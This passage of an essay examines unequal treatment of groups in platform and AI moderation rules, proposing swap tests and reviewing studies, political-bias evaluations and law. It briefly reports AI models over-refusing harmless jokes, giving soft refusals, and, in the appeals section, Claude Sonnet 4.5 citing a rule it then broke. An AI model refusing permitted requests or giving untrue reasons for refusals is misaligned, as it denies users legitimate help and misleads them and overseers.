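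An experiment could separate the two. Each participant would read a short platform rule and then see what the platform did with two posts containing the same insult, one about group A and one about group B. There would be six versions, assigned at random:

| Version | What the rule bans | Post about A | Post about B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The insult about either group | Removed | Removed |
| 2 | Nothing | Left up | Left up |
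| 3 | The insult about A only | Removed | Left up |
| 4 | The insult about B only | Left up | Removed |
| 5 | The insult about either group | Removed | Left up |
| 6 | The insult about either group | Left up | Removed |

Versions 3 and 4 have a written asymmetry, and versions 5 and 6 have an enforcement asymmetry. If L₁ is the average legitimacy rating in version 1, and so on, the cost of a written asymmetry is

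½(L₁ + L₂) − ½(L₃ + L₄).

The cost of an enforcement asymmetry is the same expression with L₅ and L₆ in place of L₃ and L₄.

This comparison cancels out people's agreement with the individual decisions. Someone who wants both posts removed agrees with two decisions in version 1, none in version 2, and one each in versions 3 and 4. Someone who wants only the post about A removed agrees with one decision each in versions 1 and 2, two in version 3, and none in version 4. In both cases, the average is one decision for versions 1 and 2 and one for versions 3 and 4. If people only add up the decisions they like, the result is therefore zero. Anything above zero is a penalty for the inequality itself.

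The experiment wouldn't need to be unusually large. If ratings vary about as much as the legitimacy ratings in Weber and colleagues' study (a standard deviation of 1.4 on a 7-point scale), about 385 people per version, or 2,300 in total, would give an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point drop in ratings. That's fewer people than Shim and Jhaver surveyed.

Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with several pairs of groups, because people may resent a rule that protects only White people more than one that protects only Black people. Comparing versions 3 and 4 would test this, if the researchers first asked participants what they would do with each post. The same design would work for AI models if researchers replaced the posts with two requests for jokes and the removal with a refusal.

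## How can rules be written and tested so that more people accept them?

Companies have to write their rules without waiting for that experiment. If people judge a rule-maker mainly by whether they agree with its decisions, the rule probably matters more than the appeal form, because the rule determines most decisions.

### One rule about jokes, drafted three ways

Suppose an AI developer needs a rule about which jokes its model will write, and considers three drafts:

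- **Group list:** "Don't write jokes that demean women or Black, Jewish, Muslim, gay or transgender people."
- **Characteristics:** "Don't write jokes that demean people for their race, religion, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation or disability."
- **Severity:** "Don't write jokes that call any group less than human or wish harm on it."

The table shows what a model that followed each draft perfectly would do with four requests.

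| Request | Group list | Characteristics | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly joke about Jewish grandmothers who overfeed their guests | Write | Write | Write |
| A joke whose punchline is that women are stupid | Refuse | Refuse | Write |
| The same joke about men | Write | Refuse | Write |
| A joke that calls poor people vermin who deserve to starve | Write | Write | Refuse |

The group list is the easiest rule to apply, and it protects the groups its writers think are most exposed to harm. But it fails a swap test by design, and anyone who asks for the second and third jokes can post screenshots of the unequal treatment. The developer would need a reason for the list that passes the test for a principled asymmetry. The list also allows the cruelest of the four jokes.

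If rules name characteristics such as sex, rather than particular groups, they protect men and women equally. But they also make the model refuse mild jokes about men, much as Facebook's software once focused mostly on mild contempt for white people and men. They still don't protect poor people, because poverty isn't on the list.

The severity draft is the only one that prohibits the joke about vermin, and it has no list of groups for people to argue over. It also fits the surveys in which the harshness of a post mattered more to people than its target. But it allows a joke that women are stupid, which many users would expect a company to prohibit. The line is also hard to draw, because "parasite" is both a common insult for a lazy relative and a common word in genocidal propaganda.

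A developer could combine the last two drafts, banning both demeaning jokes based on the listed characteristics and the most severe jokes about anyone. The model would then write the first joke and refuse the other three. Meta's two tiers are a little like this, since they protect migrants only from the worst attacks. I think the combination is the best starting point for a general-purpose model, although it leads to the most refusals and still protects poor people less than Catholics.

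All the drafts allow the joke about grandmothers, yet GPT-4o refused most harmless jokes when the request had a White speaker joking about Black people. Choosing a different draft would not fix this, because those refusals would break any of the draft rules.

### Do readers understand the rule the same way?

In *Does the Community Understand the Community Guidelines?*, Quint, Theocharis and colleagues (2026) asked lab participants whether posts broke the guidelines of ten platforms. Participants interpreted the guidelines inconsistently, especially the longer ones. Longer guidelines may also contain more complicated rules, so the researchers ran a second, preregistered experiment with shortened versions of Meta's guidelines. Shortening them without simplifying the rules didn't reduce disagreement about what Meta moderates.

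A company that wants agreement therefore has to simplify the rule itself, not just shorten the text. The severity draft is the shortest of the three but has some of the vaguest words. Quint and colleagues recommend clearer guidance built around examples, and the joke rule could use the four requests and their answers. Shim and Jhaver found that guidelines with examples also made a reporting process seem slightly more transparent, but people can find a process transparent and still misread the rule.

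A developer can test for misreading before publishing anything. It would give a draft and a set of requests to a few hundred people and ask which requests the draft forbids. If a share p of them say that it forbids a particular request, two readers picked at random agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

If 70% of readers say a draft rule forbids a particular joke, two readers picked at random will agree only 58% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing. If 95% say so, two readers will agree about 90% of the time. The developer could keep the draft with the highest average agreement, but should also compare answers between groups. If 90% of women but 50% of men think the draft forbids a joke, the developer can expect complaints from both groups.

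### "Be nice" or "don't be mean"

Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, studied how the phrasing of rules relates to what people think of the moderators. They collected 67,545 rules from 5,225 Reddit communities between April 2018 and December 2023 and classified them with GPT-4o. They also sorted 3.8 million posts and comments about how moderators ran these communities. In the average community, 11% were positive and 32% were negative.

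Communities talked about their moderators more positively if they had rules telling people what to do ("Be nice!"), and more negatively if they had rules telling people what not to do ("Don't be mean!") or rules that mentioned bans. The researchers adjusted for each community's size and topic, but friendly moderators may both write friendly rules and treat people well, so the study doesn't show that rewording a rule would help.

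It's also hard to phrase a limit as encouragement. "Joke about what people do, not what they're worth" sounds friendlier than any of the three drafts, but a user couldn't tell from it whether the model will write that men are stupid. The developer could open with that sentence and follow it with the ban and the examples.

New rules bring a short-lived benefit. Leibmann and colleagues studied 6,645 cases in which a community added a type of rule it hadn't had before. The share of positive comments rose by 0.61 percentage points right after the change and the share of negative ones fell by 0.77, but the effect had worn off after about six months. Moderators may pay more attention for a while after changing a rule.

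The finding closest to unequal protection concerns rules that apply "to users differently for identical content", such as a requirement that moderators approve people before they can post. Only 21% of communities had such a rule. In those communities, the share of positive comments was 1.83 points higher, about a sixth more than average. So people don't always resent unequal treatment of speakers, at least in a community they chose to join and can easily leave. However, the classifier was less accurate for this type of rule than for most others, and a rule about who may post is very different from a rule about who may insult whom.

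### Who fills the gaps

However carefully a company writes its rule, someone has to decide whether a particular joke is demeaning. For an AI model, the people who decide include the workers who label training examples. Chen and Lee (2026) asked how much it matters who these workers are in *Whose Judgments Count?*.

One study used an existing dataset in which 16,221 Americans rated the toxicity of 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan and said whether each should stay up. People judged the same comments differently. After adjustment for age, education and politics, women wanted to remove 33% of them and men 30%. Asian respondents wanted to remove 39%, Black respondents 35% and Hispanic respondents 33%, all more than White respondents.

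Chen and Lee then simulated moderation teams. In each run they drew 20 respondents with a chosen mix of identities. For each comment, one randomly chosen member who had rated it decided whether it stayed up. Chen and Lee defined a group's protection as the percentage by which these removals lowered the average toxicity of the remaining comments, as rated by that group. If women's average rating fell from 2.0 to 1.6, for example, protection for women would be 20%.

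A group generally got more protection when more of its members were on the team. As the share of men rose from 10% to 90%, women's protection fell from 22.5% to 12%. A team that matched the U.S. population protected women slightly more than men (17.5% against 14.9%), while a team that resembled Reddit's moderators protected men slightly more than women (15.0% against 12.1%).

Proportional representation among moderators didn't give every group equal protection. Lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) people got less protection than others until they made up about 40% of the moderation team, far above their share of the population. When five moderators decided by majority vote, LGB people had to make up about 70% of the team. Black respondents got the least protection of any racial group, between 10.6% and 13.5%, in all four realistic mixes of moderators that Chen and Lee tried.

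The simulation may exaggerate how far moderators protect their own group. Each comment had only about five ratings, so a moderator who removed one was often the only member of a small group to have rated it. If the moderator's own rating counts toward the group's average, some of the apparent solidarity is moderators agreeing with themselves. The majority-vote versions showed the same pattern and should be less affected by this. Each respondent rated about 31 comments, so 20 people can supply recorded decisions on about 620 at most, and nearly all the other votes were a model's predictions.

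"Protection" here also refers to how toxic the surviving comments look to a group, not to whom they attack. The result for Black respondents therefore means that the surviving comments still looked toxic to them, not that attacks on Black people stayed up. The respondents gave their own opinions without a rule to follow, so the study shows how much disagreement a written rule has to overcome. The severity draft leaves the most to personal judgment, so it is probably the most affected by who sits on the team.

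Chen and Lee suggest "jury learning", a method that lets developers choose which groups' judgments a classifier learns from, and in what proportions. Giving LGB people 40% of the votes would be an unequal rule about moderators, and it would need a stated reason as much as an unequal rule about jokes does. Earlier experiments found that people consider experts and balanced juries more legitimate than panels of ordinary users, but those experiments didn't measure whom the panels protect.

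### Honest reasons and useful appeals

A user whose request fails should learn why, but a model often can't say. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained its refusal to criticize Turkey's president with a rule about all political figures, and then wrote flyers against Donald Trump. A company could give more reliable notices by separating three situations:

- **A separate filter blocked the request.** The software knows which category triggered the block and can name it.
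- **A law or a government demand is responsible.** The notice can name the country, as the Oversight Board recommends.
- **The model declined by itself.** Nobody knows the cause for certain. A second program can compare the request with the written rule and report whether the rule covers it.

In the last case, someone who asked for the joke about Jewish grandmothers might read: "The model declined this request. Our rules allow jokes like this, so the refusal may be a mistake." This message is less satisfying than a confident explanation, but it's true and gives the user grounds to complain.

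A company can also check whether the reasons its model gives are true. If a model refuses a joke about women because it "doesn't joke about anyone's intelligence", the company can ask for the same joke about men. It could then publish the share of reasons that still hold when the group is changed.

Appeals are harder to get right, because being able to contest a decision can leave disappointed users thinking less of that decision. Users who appeal over unequal treatment should at least be able to attach the comparable case, and the company should say which of the two decisions its rule supports. YouTube and Amazon each ended up restricting both sides after a complaint, which made the treatment equal but may be the wrong correction if the rule allowed both.

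Appeals can also create inequality. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 100 posts each from groups A and B, and reverses half of the wrong removals that users appeal. If A's members appeal 60 and B's members appeal 20, A gets 30 posts back and B gets 10. To find wrong removals that nobody appealed, the platform has to review a random sample of unappealed decisions.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI test for political balance

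The two developers already publish something like a swap test for political viewpoints, though not for groups. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a method called Paired Prompts. Anthropic sends a model two requests on the same contentious topic from opposing sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. Another model then grades the answers on three measures:

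- **Even-handedness:** whether the two answers are equally helpful, deep and well supported
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether an answer acknowledges the other side
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines to help

The November 2025 test used 1,350 pairs across 150 topics, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader.

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
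| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The refusal rates were 5% for Opus 4.1, 3% for Sonnet 4.5, 9% for Llama 4 and close to zero for Grok 4.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, which run from "liberal charged" through neutral to "conservative charged". A GPT-5 model scores each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1, looking for five faults:

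- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying it
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side selectively
- refusing without good reason

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than its earlier models, including GPT-4o (0.107) and o3 (0.138). Both developers have since replaced the models in these tests, so the methods will stay useful longer than the scores.

These tests are open to criticism because each developer chose the questions, defined a good answer, and used its own model as the grader. Anthropic partly addresses this by also grading a subsample with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar exercise. But two models can make the same mistakes, and Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows that the graders sometimes judged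 even-handedness differently. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, which is a soft refusal that a test of unequal treatment has to catch.

The choice of questions matters more in OpenAI's test, because its five versions of a question don't just swap one political side for the other. On immigration, the mildly liberal version is about why conservatives oppose immigrants from the southern border, and the mildly conservative one is about the biggest costs of an open border, so they call for different answers. OpenAI found that charged liberal questions reduced its models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. The models may be easier to pull to the left, or the liberal questions may be harsher.

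Anthropic's ranking has a different weakness, which is that the company tested Claude, Grok 4 and Llama 4 with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without any. Anthropic notes that system prompts can noticeably change a model's even-handedness, so this difference may explain part of the 5-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

Headline figures also leave out which side fared worse and how common bias is among political answers. If a 94% score means that 6% of pairs fell short, that is about 80 pairs, and it matters a great deal whether conservatives fared worse in 40 of them or in all 80. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show political bias, but most conversations aren't about politics. If, hypothetically, 2% of responses were political, the rate among those could be as high as 0.5%.

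Anthropic says that its test for political bias mainly covers U.S. politics and only single exchanges, and that political bias has no agreed definition. It has published its questions and grading instructions so others can rerun the test or replace the questions.

### What a public swap test would report

A regular public test of group rules could be as open as Anthropic but have an outside body choose the questions, with critics from different sides submitting pairs of questions. Each round should use new questions, because developers could train their models on published ones. The test should cover the website as well as the API, and repeat some requests to measure how much a model's answers vary by chance.

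The table shows part of an invented report on a model whose developer has adopted the combined joke rule. Each refusal rate is based on 400 different requests, and the intervals treat the answers as independent.

| Groups compared | Type of joke | Refused, first group | Refused, second group | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, men | Allowed by the rule | 4% | 2% | 2 (−0.4 to 4.4) |
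| Women, men | Banned by the rule | 88% | 61% | 27 (21 to 33) |
| Poor, wealthy | Allowed by the rule | 15% | 3% | 12 (8 to 16) |
| Poor, wealthy | Banned by the rule | 90% | 85% | 5 (0.4 to 9.6) |

The model's errors on jokes about men and jokes about poor people need opposite corrections. It writes 39% of the banned jokes about men, so the developer should make it refuse more of them or admit that the rule is different for men. It refuses harmless jokes about poor people that the rule allows, so the developer should make it write more of them. The developer could not tell these two problems apart from a single measure of how unevenly the model refuses jokes.

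The gaps keep their signs, so a reader can see which group each one favors. A full report would also give:

- the exact model version, the dates and the languages tested
- the text of the developer's rule at the time
- the share of refusals with a stated reason, and how many of those reasons survived a swap
- the number of comparisons
- the change since the previous round

Testing 33 identities this way, as many as Kim and colleagues used, would take 26,400 requests per model (33 × 2 × 400), which is not much for a company or a university. Deciding which pairs are comparable would be harder. The report could avoid some of that argument by publishing every group's refusal rates and letting readers choose their own comparisons.

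With such a test, people who accept or reject the rule would know how the model applies it. The test might not make people trust a developer more, and a company that publishes a 27-point gap could well lose some trust at first.

### What the law requires

Four legal measures affect how far companies can treat groups unequally, and how far governments can stop them.

| Measure | Who is bound | Effect on unequal rules | Status |
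|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms operating in the EU | They must enforce their own terms objectively | Applied to all platforms from February 2024 |
| *Moody v. NetChoice* | U.S. governments | Limits laws that force platforms to carry every viewpoint | Decided in July 2024; both cases went back to lower courts |
| U.S. order on "woke AI" | Companies selling language models to federal agencies | The models must be ideologically neutral | Signed in July 2025; purchasing guidance followed in December 2025 |
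| FTC policy statement | Companies that market AI in the U.S. | Undisclosed ideological steering may count as deception | Proposed in July 2026 |

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to apply their terms in a "diligent, objective and proportionate" way, with regard for users' fundamental rights. Platforms that remove a user's post must also give reasons and a way to complain. In *Written for Lawyers or Users?*, Nahrgang, Weidmann and colleagues describe the Act as an attempt to make mostly opaque moderation more transparent. The duty of objectivity mainly concerns how platforms enforce their rules. A platform would have trouble defending itself if it removed comparisons of Hindus to insects but left up the same comparisons about Mormons. It probably would not have trouble if it evenly applied a published rule about migrants.

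American law gives companies more freedom. Texas had barred large platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida had passed a related law. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court sent both cases back for further analysis, but the majority wrote that a platform that compiles a feed by its own standards is engaged in protected expression, and that a state can't override those choices to get the balance of opinion it prefers. It is less clear how far this protects AI systems. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether the Constitution would still protect a platform that left an AI tool to decide what was hateful.

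President Trump's 2025 order avoids that problem by covering only what the government buys. It requires models to be truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan", and lets companies satisfy part of the requirement by disclosing documents such as system prompts.

The *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), proposed by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the U.S. consumer protection agency, reaches much further. It says that companies that distort their systems' answers to achieve undisclosed ideological goals could be deceiving consumers. The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments, and the comment period closed on July 31. At the end of August, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the statement as a proposal. A company could avoid liability by disclosing its model's aims, but *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement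 on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what customers expect, so a sentence deep in the terms of service probably wouldn't be enough.

### When governments demand neutrality

The FTC proposal drew strong objections. Writing for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, objects that the proposal names no false advertisement or deceived consumer and ignores *Moody*. The law firm BCLP notes in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, and that the real one is an ordinary case of misleading product claims.

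Masnick (2026), in *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke*, raises the objection most relevant to asymmetry, which is that he expects the FTC to punish only answers that Trump's supporters dislike. He reports that a former FTC lawyer sarcastically asked the agency for a quarterly "schedule of values". Masnick is a fierce critic of the agency and was writing before the comment period had closed, so this is a prediction, but the FTC's text gives some grounds for it. Its example of distortion is a company that corrects what it sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. Trump's order likewise names diversity, equity and inclusion as the ideology to keep out of models. Neither offers a comparable example from the right, so a company deciding which bias to fix first would know which one the government had in mind.

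A rule that focuses on deliberate steering could create another inequality by making it riskier for developers to correct a bias than to leave it alone. Suppose a model has learned from its training data to refuse jokes about one group more than another. The developer hasn't deliberately steered the model, so it has little to disclose. If it then trains the model to treat both groups alike, it has changed the answers to serve a goal, and might have to defend that goal as one that consumers expect. Calvert contrasts the FTC's speculation about secret agendas with the Oversight Board's evidence that models refuse to criticize repressive governments. The Board couldn't determine why the models refuse, so a policy aimed at hidden intentions could miss the problem.

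The FTC also wants to override state laws that take the opposite approach. Its main example is Colorado's AI Act, which banned "algorithmic discrimination", but *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the state had already repealed those regulations. Both governments would say they were preventing bias, yet the FTC might see a developer that followed Colorado's idea of equal treatment as distorting its model.

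Governments could avoid much of this by requiring companies to publish the results of swap tests, rather than judging the companies' answers themselves. The requirement would cover both learned and deliberate differences in treatment, whichever group they favored. Someone would still have to choose which pairs to test, and a government that did so could start with the ones that embarrass its opponents.
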